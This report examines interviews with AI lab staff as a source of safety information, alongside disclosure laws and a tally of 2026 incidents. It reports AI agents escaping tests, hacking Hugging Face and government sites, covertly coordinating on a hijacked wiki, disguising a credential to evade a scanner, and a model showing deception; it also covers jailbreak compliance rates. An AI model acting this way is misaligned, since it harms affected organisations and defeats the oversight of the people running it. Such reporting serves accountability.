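# Interviews with AI lab staff as a source of safety information

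## What do AI labs publish about safety, and what do their staff add in interviews?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek. Outsiders learn about the safety of those models in two ways. The first is formal disclosure, which means written statements that a lab issues as its own, such as the report it publishes with a new model or a filing it sends to a regulator. The second is what researchers, executives and former employees say on podcasts, to reporters and at conferences. They occasionally mention a fact about a lab's models or practices that no formal document contains, which this report calls an interview disclosure.

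A lab is responsible for what its formal documents say, and it publishes them at set times, usually when it releases a model. Staff who give interviews speak only for themselves, and they can do so at any time, including the months when a lab is already using a model it has not announced.

### The formal documents

A lab publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes what the model can do, which tests the lab ran for dangerous abilities, and what safeguards it added. A safety framework is more general and sets out which dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it does when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from the viewpoint of an imaginary lab. Its headings include monitoring after release, the use of outside assessors, and the division of responsibility for risk within the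 company.

In a risk report, such as Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report, a lab argues that the danger from a model is acceptably low given what the lab knows about it. Anthropic let METR examine its argument. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic shared existing internal materials and answered METR's written and spoken questions. An incident report describes what went wrong, who was harmed, what caused it and what the lab did next.

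Labs began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. When California's legislature passed its AI law in 2025, it acknowledged that this was already industry practice among major developers, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

### What the law now requires

That law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its effective date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it every year, and publish any material change, with the reason for it, within 30 days (*California SB 53*, 2025, archived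 by AGORA). When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

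New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's main definitions and publication duties almost word for word, but enforcement differs. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may write further reporting rules. Both statutes forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois has since enacted a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

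The AI Act is the binding law in the European Union. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with it. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Act's duties applied from 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office, its enforcement body, began that work in August 2026.

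A lab that signs the code's chapter on safety and security promises the AI Office much more written information than any system card contains, including several things the public hears about mainly from podcasts. According to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the lab's "Model Report" must include, among other things, how the lab has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the techniques the lab plans to use on the model over the next six months. The lab's framework must also include estimates of when it expects to have a model in a higher risk tier.

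| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 for new models |
| For the public | Safety framework; transparency report with each new frontier model | The same | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
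| For the regulator | Incident reports; summaries, normally quarterly, of risk from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Full Model Report; incident reports |
| Deadline for a first incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California and New York also require AI labs to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

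Much of this information goes to regulators but not to the public. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws in both California and New York. California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year to the legislature and the governor starting in 2027, and New York's office must do so starting in 2028, but the incident information in these reports will be anonymous and aggregated. Labs may also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

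The laws' definitions further limit what labs must report. Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that a lab uses only in its own work triggers no transparency report, however capable it is. Most incidents count only if someone is hurt. Unauthorised copying of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), for example, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The European code has no such injury condition for serious cybersecurity breaches. The effect of the states' definitions became clear in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California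 to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### The gap around internal deployment

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. It matters for safety because that work includes building the next model. If a model that writes training code or generates training data had picked up bad goals, or if an intruder had tampered with it, it could corrupt safety research or pass flaws on to its successors. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model the way they can test a public one.

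Charnock and colleagues at the research programme MATS reviewed the regulations and found that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what labs should make public about internal deployment. They drew up fifteen questions for labs to answer, in four groups, and cited cases where labs had already published such information.

| Group | What labs should disclose | Examples already public |
|---|---|---|
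| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of in-house computing that internal models use; where their abilities differ from those of public models | Scores on two such tests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, at model releases; Anthropic's results for its Mythos model, including a leap in hacking ability, before release |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | OpenAI's statement that researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug a Codex training run; Anthropic's that Mythos was in wide internal use late in its development |
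| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place; attempts to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how well humans can monitor the model's reasoning | OpenAI's account of how it monitors internal coding agents |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; worrying behaviours the lab watches for, and its planned response; how the lab reviews its practices; who has access | Anthropic's 24-hour testing window before wide internal use of Mythos Preview; OpenAI's policy for staff who want to raise concerns |

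The right-hand column is less reassuring than its length suggests, because several entries rest on a sentence or two in a longer document. On usage, Charnock and colleagues cite labs that name tasks, but none that states how many hours its models run unsteered or how much of the training pipeline a person checks. The amount of human review is one of four items they would ask for first, along with the behaviours a lab monitors, the differences in ability between internal and public models, and the safeguards in place. They chose these four because they judged the benefits to be large and the risk to the companies small. That seems optimistic for human review, since they also accept that a lab admitting to light oversight could attract scrutiny from regulators and the public.

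Labs have other reasons to withhold information. Figures on computing could reveal a lab's strategy or push rivals to speed up their own automated research. A detailed description of a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to evade it, possibly including the model. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, add that a lab that must publish whatever it finds may look less hard. They would address most of these concerns by having labs give the public high-level summaries and give regulators or trusted evaluators the details. The public would therefore not see the details even if every lab agreed. Labs would report after any significant change, and at least every 90 days.

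The paper concedes that a lab could still understate its risks in what it publishes if nobody outside can check. It says labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That deters them only if someone eventually finds out what really happened.

An earlier paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), examined internal deployment for the safety organisation Apollo Research and acknowledged a significant information gap. Because the written record was thin, it drew part of its evidence that labs were using AI in-house from executives' spoken remarks.

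### The kinds of interview

Long technical podcasts leave the fullest record. A host familiar with the research interviews one guest for an hour or more and often posts a transcript, so the guest has room to qualify an answer and readers can check the wording later. In 2025, for example, Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast), interviewed Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind about *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper that Albanie had co-written and the lab had already published. They discussed the paper's assumptions and its proposed defences against misuse and misaligned models. Listeners to an episode like this learn why the authors made an assumption and how firmly one of them holds it. The paper gets credit for first disclosure, meaning the earliest public appearance of a fact through any channel. Each remark in the episode is still worth checking,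 because a guest can reveal new information while explaining published work.

Reporters decide which answers from a press interview to publish. Stix and colleagues cite Josh Tyrangiel's Bloomberg Businessweek interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for his forecast that artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) would arrive before 2029. The printed answer may leave out qualifications that Altman made. But reporters can check with a second source before publishing, which podcast hosts rarely do.

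Labs also run their own shows, such as *The OpenAI Podcast*, where the company chooses the guests and controls the editing. An employee's remarks on such a show count as interview disclosures because they are still one person's speech, but few are likely to embarrass the employer.

Public question sessions are harder to control. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code". Such answers are on video and easy to date, but they are short, and the format seldom allows a follow-up question to clarify what the speaker meant.

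Staff may also talk to a reporter who agrees not to name them. They risk less this way and can be franker. But readers can't tell whether the source ran the test in question or only heard about it, so they have to trust the reporter's checking.

Leaked documents differ from interviews because they contain what a lab's staff wrote for one another. The main doubts are whether a leaked memo is genuine and complete, and a speaker's memory or motives matter much less. Whistleblower complaints differ from both because they go to an authority and may never become public. The AI Office has opened a tool through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations, and the European Commission promises to keep these reports confidential. Under SB 53, employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, as are incident reports. If an employee files a complaint and later describes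 the same events on a podcast, only the podcast counts as an interview disclosure.

### Three questions for every disclosure

To check whether an interview was the first place a piece of safety information appeared, a researcher has to search everything the lab had published by that date, including the back pages of system cards. "First" here means first in public. When an engineer mentions an unreleased model on a podcast, the lab may already have assessed the model's risks in a summary for California's Office of Emergency Services that outsiders cannot request.

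Amodei's remark is specific enough for events to count against it because it gives a number and a deadline, although it doesn't specify whose code he means, and a defender could later use that ambiguity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a podcast interviewer about working in the age of AI, "I think with AI and work with my colleagues." Stix and colleagues also quote this remark, as a sign that AI is used at the highest levels of a company. It may well be sincere, but it gives an outsider almost nothing to check.

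Corroboration of a staff member's claim has to come from a source that does not depend on that person. A colleague who attended the same briefing adds little. A later system card is useful because it puts the company on record, but it still relies on the lab's own data. Outside testing is stronger. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also mention a 2026 METR report on the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their strongest in-house models. Both exercises depended on access that the labs chose to give.

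## How much safety information comes out in interviews first?

No one appears to have counted systematically how often safety information from AI labs first becomes public in an interview. The closest thing to a count is one researcher's guess that working inside a lab gives about two and a half months of foresight. A small tally of recent disclosures also suggests that interviews play a modest role. Of fourteen main disclosures about OpenAI and Anthropic between July and November 2026, eight came first from the labs, two from unnamed sources talking to a reporter, and two from the organisations whose systems the models had entered. The other two are hard to assign to a single channel. No named employee was the first to disclose any of the fourteen, on a podcast or in the press.

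### Why a count is hard

Nobody keeps a list of everything the labs have disclosed, so researchers have no total from which to calculate the share that comes from interviews. Labs also publish information in system cards, blog posts, research papers and posts on X.

A list of safety disclosures drawn from memory or news coverage will contain too many striking cases. An employee who exposes a hidden incident makes headlines, but an engineer who mentions on a podcast how often the lab repeats a certain test probably does not, nor does a routine figure in a system card. The list could therefore overstate or understate how much information comes out in interviews first.

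Much of the interview record is also unindexed audio. Software can now transcribe it cheaply, but someone still has to pick out each factual claim and check it against the lab's earlier publications, which takes far longer than listening to the interview.

Existing databases of AI incidents are little help. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to write its incident summaries, lists one event twice and gives the wrong year both times. In that event, OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki and used it as a message board. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, while its *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has it starting in May 2023. It began in May 2026, according to Seetharaman and Satter, the Reuters reporters who broke the story in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously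 undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

It is also unclear what should count as one disclosure. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced six incidents together, and ten days later unnamed sources told the news site Axios about tens of thousands. If each incident counts separately, those in the Axios story far outnumber all others disclosed that year. If each announcement counts once, the two count equally, although OpenAI described its six incidents and the sources gave little more than a total.

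### What inside information is worth

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even when they have bad goals. In May 2026, its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, tried to estimate the advantage lab employees have over outsiders. *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, compares two ways Shlegeris could learn more. He could have a crystal ball showing him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now, or he could take a job at a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic and learn what its staff learn. The value of the inside information is measured by the *n* at which both options are equally useful for making AI go well. His median guess is 2.5 months. Lab employees he asked gave a similar figure, though he would like someone to run a proper survey.

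The estimate is this low because Shlegeris thinks labs keep few secrets that matter much for safety. Lab staff used to have a large advantage in knowing what new models could do. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first and longest stage of its training, about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months, from November 2023 at the latest until September 2024. Competition has since pushed labs to release models soon after they finish testing them. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results about one month after it began using the model internally.

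Shlegeris considers technical secrets about how labs build their models the least important kind of secret, though he names a few exceptions. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI's staff also learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on long tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains in ability. Both facts would have helped people forecast AI progress. But the public now knows most of what matters for safety about these advances, and people can learn a good deal about how training works from models with downloadable weights.

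Shlegeris thinks employees' most important advantage is their knowledge of the safety work itself. They know how a lab trains a model to behave well, which problems keep coming up, and how the lab fixes them. Very little is public about "character training", the part of training that shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misaligned, and whether managers are likely to decide well under pressure. Some insiders he knows have moderately changed their view of the risk because of what they learned at work, while others say it made little difference.

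Release dates and test scores usually become public anyway, so an employee who mentions them in an interview gives listeners the news only a few weeks early. But details of how the lab combines safety training with the rest of training, or how managers responded to a bad test result, may never appear in a formal document. If Shlegeris is right about where the advantage lies, a good interviewer should spend more time on these subjects than on the next model.

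The 2.5 months is also closer to an upper limit on what interviews add than to an estimate of it. The figure is for someone with access to everything a technical employee would normally learn, and no guest tells a podcast host all of that. Shlegeris reckons that even becoming an employee would close only somewhat more than half of the information gap between himself and the company's chief executive, and it would tell him little about rival labs. On the other hand, he is unusually well informed for an outsider, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears industry gossip. A reader without such contacts knows less to begin with and would learn more from the same interview.

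Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink in the near term, because competition is now too strong for any lab to hold back a leading model for seven months. He thinks the gap could widen sharply later, if one lab's models speed up its own research so much that it gets far ahead of its competitors. That lab would have less reason to release its best models and more reason to keep them secret. Two months of missing information would also matter more by then, because more would happen in that time.

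Part of that later picture had appeared by November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the labs were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The reason differed from the one Shlegeris gave: Mills's sources described models that the labs had struggled to make safe enough to release. The effect on outsiders would be much the same. If the labs keep their best models internal, they don't have to publish system cards for them, and the public has to rely more on what staff say.

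### Fourteen disclosures from July to November 2026

The tally below covers disclosures about OpenAI and Anthropic from 1 July to 30 November 2026, and gives some evidence of how safety information gets out. It includes disclosures that revealed something new about how a lab's models behaved, how the lab tested or used them, or whether it would release them. An announcement that covers several incidents counts once, and later details about the same event are not counted.

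The rule leaves out some well-known items. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter on 28 July calling for a deliberately paced approach to automated AI research, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The letter expressed a shared view and revealed nothing about any particular lab's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described new safeguards and further checks, but it followed up on incidents that Anthropic had already announced.

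| Date (2026) | Disclosure | Lab | First channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | AI agents' attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | The victim |
| 20 July | Pause in internal use of a model that got round restrictions | OpenAI | The lab |
| 30 July | Claude models' access to three organisations' systems | Anthropic | The lab |
| 4 September | Agents' takeover of a German wiki | OpenAI | Outside researchers and unnamed insiders, through the press |
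| 16 September | Six further incidents | OpenAI | The lab |
| Week of 21 September | Rate at which Opus 5.5 tried to escape a test environment | Anthropic | The lab |
| 24 September | Breach of an Australian Medicare statistics site | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister, apparently |
| 26 September | Tens of thousands of incidents under investigation | Both | Unnamed sources, through the press |
| 28 September | Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The press; original source unknown |
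| 2 October | Breach of another Australian agency | OpenAI | The lab |
| 9 October | Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Anthropic | The lab |
| November | Safety test results for Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | The lab |
| 18 November | Figures on how much AI research OpenAI's agents can do | OpenAI | The lab |
| 24 November | Staff fears about unreleased models | Both | Unnamed sources, through the press |

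Several of the labs' eight reflected badly on them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that an internal model had got out of a restricted environment and had disguised a credential so that a scanner would miss it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed intrusions that had gone unnoticed by the two victims Anthropic managed to contact. These examples count against the idea that embarrassing facts emerge only through leaks.

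All four disclosures that concerned Anthropic alone came from Anthropic, while OpenAI was the first source for four of its eight. This may be partly because reporters and outside researchers were looking harder at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Four cases are too few to say that Anthropic is more open.

Several entries depend on judgement. Hugging Face announced the attack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own five days later. If the attack and the culprit count as separate facts, OpenAI gets one more first disclosure, for nine out of fifteen. The table lists the Medicare breach under Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported his remarks on 24 September. OpenAI's *How we will do better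 for Australia* (2026) apologised four days later for the breaches and the company's response. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) then credited OpenAI with the next such disclosure.

In the wiki story, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the agents' messages on the open internet without needing help from inside OpenAI. The public learned mainly from two unnamed people, who spoke to Reuters, that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and had kept it quiet. Seetharaman and Satter describe the two as "familiar with the matter", which need not mean that they worked at OpenAI, but Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune*, refers to them as unnamed OpenAI employees. If they were employees, this second part of the story counts as an interview disclosure, but the Reuters wording leaves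 that uncertain.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), the Axios story of 26 September, has a similar problem, as most of its claims come from "sources", with no indication of where they work. The story also shows how a figure from anonymous sources can add to a published one. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in adversarial tests that it could not solve without escaping. The sources said that labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. A small percentage of so many runs can be a very large number of incidents, though many will be failed attempts inside tests that the labs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

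The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). An employee may have tipped off the newspaper, or OpenAI may have briefed it in advance.

Three more facts from late September qualify under the rule, but the table omits them because it isn't clear who made them public first. They are OpenAI's leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users, its agents' attempts to hack US government sites, and a pause in training its most capable models. Mills attributes the first two to company statements, unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson on the third. If OpenAI announced all three itself, the labs' total would be eleven out of seventeen. If unnamed insiders speaking to reporters were behind all three, and behind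 the wiki and GPT-6.1 Astra stories too, the insiders' total would be seven out of seventeen, still less than half.

### What the tally misses

The tally probably undercounts podcasts because it draws on company publications and news reports. A remark in a long technical interview would appear only if a reporter wrote about it. A fair test would take every interview that the labs' staff gave in, say, one month, extract the factual claims, and check whether each was already public. Until someone does that, the zero for named employees means only that they did not break any of that period's biggest stories.

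Most of the entries also concern incidents, which are especially likely to come out through channels other than interviews. If a model breaks into someone's server, the owner may notice, and if agents write thousands of messages on a public wiki, anyone can find them. Outsiders have no comparable way to notice when a lab changes its character training or a manager overrules a safety researcher. Shlegeris thinks these are the subjects insiders know most about, and they rarely produce a specific event that can be dated.

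Counting events rather than details leaves out what staff add when they speak to the press. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), an Axios story, covered the company's announcement of 16 September, so the company gets credit for disclosing the incidents. But Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, also told Axios that model capabilities had "grown faster than we expected" and that there were things OpenAI could change internally. After the *Journal* report on GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model had shown high levels of deception. Counting details would probably credit named staff with a few first disclosures of this kind.

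The fourteen cases are not a random sample, and they would be too few for a precise answer even if they were. In a random sample, eight out of fourteen would be compatible with a true share for the labs anywhere from about a third to about four fifths. The labs also probably published more about incidents in these months than they would have in a quieter year, because 15 US states had demanded that evidence be preserved after the Hugging Face attack (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*) and both labs were searching their own records for similar cases. The tally does not cover Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI or the Chinese labs.

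### Who was first, and who prompted the disclosure

A lab that publishes a fact first may have been prompted by someone else's disclosure. The table lists Anthropic as the first to publish the three intrusions it announced on 30 July, which it found by reviewing 141,006 old test runs. Anthropic began that review in response to OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, which itself followed a blog post by Hugging Face.

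The wiki story probably had a similar effect. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. It said then that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and it promised a framework within weeks. On 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters story, it published the six incidents and new disclosure rules. Chen called the step voluntary and believed no law required it. Still, the timing suggests that the outside researchers and the unnamed insiders deserve part of the credit for this disclosure, which is listed in the table as OpenAI's alone. Counting only first appearances therefore understates what leaks and interviews achieve.

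Interviews also cannot reveal what staff do not yet know. The earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions took place in April, but the company found it only in late July, and it published six days after identifying all three. An employee who went on a podcast in May could not have mentioned it. In the wiki case, insiders knew for weeks while the public did not. When OpenAI wrote on 20 July about the model it had paused, it had fixed the problems and restored limited access several weeks earlier. In the wiki and OpenAI cases, a frank employee could have made the news public weeks sooner.

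OpenAI's new rules would shorten that window if the company keeps to them. Any employee may now flag suspected model misbehaviour, and staff can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, particularly ones that involve other organisations, have no such deadline. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach were both of that kind, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders are also the ones a reporter's source is most likely to reveal before OpenAI does.

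## What have interviews revealed about labs' safety tests?

Most of the test results that labs share appear in system cards, but a card has no obvious place for tests of a competitor's model, and a lab has little reason to write one for a model it cancels before release. Interviews have covered both kinds of result. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described how DeepSeek had done on Anthropic's bioweapons test. In September 2026 Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

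Neither Amodei nor the press accounts of Jain's remarks gave any scores. Anthropic later gave written figures that broadly support Amodei's claim, but they concern a later version of DeepSeek's model. They also show that Anthropic's own models refused less often than a listener might have assumed. When OpenAI released its next Astra model, the headline safety findings compared it with the last released version and left out the cancelled one.

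### Anthropic's bioweapons test of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published the weights, so anyone could download and run it. Soon afterwards Amodei appeared on ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's podcast about China and technology. He and Schneider talked mostly about export controls on AI chips, the subject of an essay Amodei had just published.

The test came up near the end of the interview, when Schneider asked whether Amodei had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei called its staff talented engineers and urged them to take the risks of AI seriously. He said Anthropic has a set of national security tests, some of which check whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no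 blocks whatsoever" against producing it.

Amodei used "worst" to describe the model's refusals, not how dangerous it was. The danger from a model also depends on what it knows. A model that answers every question about bioweapons, but with errors or with facts from an ordinary textbook, has no blocks but still gives an attacker little help. Amodei made this distinction himself a moment later: "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He added that they might become so "later this year, perhaps next year".

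Schneider then asked whether AI could be a democratising force, and the conversation did not return to the test. Amodei did not say how many questions Anthropic had asked, how it had scored the answers, or which models had done better. He was also unclear about what Anthropic had tested, referring first to "the DeepSeek models" and then to "the DeepSeek model", which could mean R1, the V3 model on which DeepSeek built it, or both.

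He also left out how Anthropic had run the model, which can matter as much as the version. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several set-ups of the same underlying OpenAI model before its release. One early set-up, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated set-up that refused every request. The set-ups with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Testers who used different set-ups could therefore have truthfully reported opposite results for the same model.

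The same problem could affect the DeepSeek result. Anthropic may have run the downloaded weights on its own machines, without any filters that DeepSeek applied to its online service, or it may have used the service. "No blocks whatsoever" would describe only the model in the first case, but the model and any filters together in the second.

### The figures Anthropic gave Congress

Seven months later, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, provided some of the missing details in writing. He had testified before the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and members sent him further questions. His answers, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), are dated 10 September and cover both the original R1 and R1-0528, a slightly modified version that DeepSeek released in May 2025.

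| | Amodei on the podcast, February 2025 | Clark's written answers, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | "The DeepSeek models" | R1 and R1-0528 |
| Number of questions | Not given | 24 for R1-0528; not given for R1 |
| Refusals | None, by implication | R1 "rarely refused"; R1-0528 refused 4 (17%) |
| Comparison | "Basically any model we'd ever tested" | Two Claude 4 models, which refused 13 (54%) and 12 (50%) |
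| Danger at the time | Not "literally dangerous" yet | No materially new national security risk |

Clark confirms that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which ran these tests, had examined the original R1, so that model is the most likely subject of Amodei's remark. He also confirms that R1 refused dangerous questions far less often than American models did, and he agrees with Amodei about how dangerous it was. Anthropic found that neither the original nor R1-0528 had abilities that would create materially new national security risks, and that the two did about equally well on its biodefence tests.

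The answers also qualify the podcast version. "Rarely refused" is weaker than "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", although someone speaking off the cuff might use either phrase for a model that refused one question in fifty. The Claude figures matter more. The two Claude 4 models did not refuse 11 and 12 of the 24 questions, or about half. The questions were about turning biological agents into weapons, and subject-matter experts had rated all of them "concerning". Representative Haley Stevens, whose question Clark was answering, had summed up his earlier testimony as showing that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests".

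That may not be a failing in Claude. Scientists who work on vaccines or disease surveillance ask questions that would worry an expert if someone else asked them, and a model that refused all of them would be of little use to those scientists. Clark does not say how many of the 24 a well-designed model should refuse, so readers can't tell how far either Claude or the more permissive R1-0528 was from the right level.

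The test had only 24 questions, but the gap is probably real. If R1-0528 and a Claude model were equally likely to refuse such questions, a gap as large as 4 versus 12 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

Even so, nobody can use these figures to check what Amodei said, because the count of 4 in 24 is for a version that did not exist when he gave the interview. DeepSeek may have trained R1-0528 to refuse a few more questions than the original, in which case Amodei could have been exactly right. Or the original may have refused about as often, in which case he was exaggerating. Clark compares the two versions' biological abilities but not their refusals. Testing both versions on the same 24 questions might not have settled the matter. Even if the original had refused none of them, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

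Anthropic could publish how many questions it asked the original R1 and how many R1 refused. This would not help an attacker, since Clark has already published both counts for R1-0528.

Refusals also matter less for a model like R1 than for one that people can use only through a company's service. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without any filter from DeepSeek. The finding about R1's abilities is therefore more useful for judging the danger from the model, but it received much less attention in the interview than the missing blocks did.

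Clark's wording on this point is not always consistent. He reports no materially new national security risk in one answer, but in another he warns that "uninhibited" models like R1-0528 could help people pursue harmful goals that a properly safeguarded model would refuse to support. Both statements can be true, because a model can save an attacker some time without making anything newly possible. But someone who read only the warning would worry more than the test results justify.

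The written answers also include results that Amodei had not mentioned on the podcast, where he described one striking result from a much broader study. The red team found that R1 was competitive with American models in mathematics but behind them on tests of reasoning and scientific understanding. It estimated that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead over China from 18 months to 6.

### What the US government found

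On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

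This is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than American ones, and it concerns a version that Anthropic had also tested. It does not show whether the original R1 had "no blocks whatsoever", as Amodei had said, because a jailbreak test measures how easily a model's refusals can be bypassed, not whether the model refuses without a jailbreak.

The American models also look much stricter in CAISI's results than Claude does in Anthropic's, probably mostly because the testers asked different kinds of questions. CAISI's requests were openly malicious, so a model had clear reason to refuse them, while an expert-level question can be worrying and still have an innocent purpose. A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of question the testers asked.

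CAISI's evaluation counts as corroboration because CAISI did not depend on Anthropic's red team for its results. The two did have ties, since Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI test Claude models, and Clark urged Congress in his answers to make the body permanent. He also welcomed its mandate to test models from foreign adversaries. That mandate gives CAISI some incentive to find faults in Chinese models, though it would be hard to invent a gap as wide as 94% against 8% in models that anyone can download.

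### What Anthropic stood to gain

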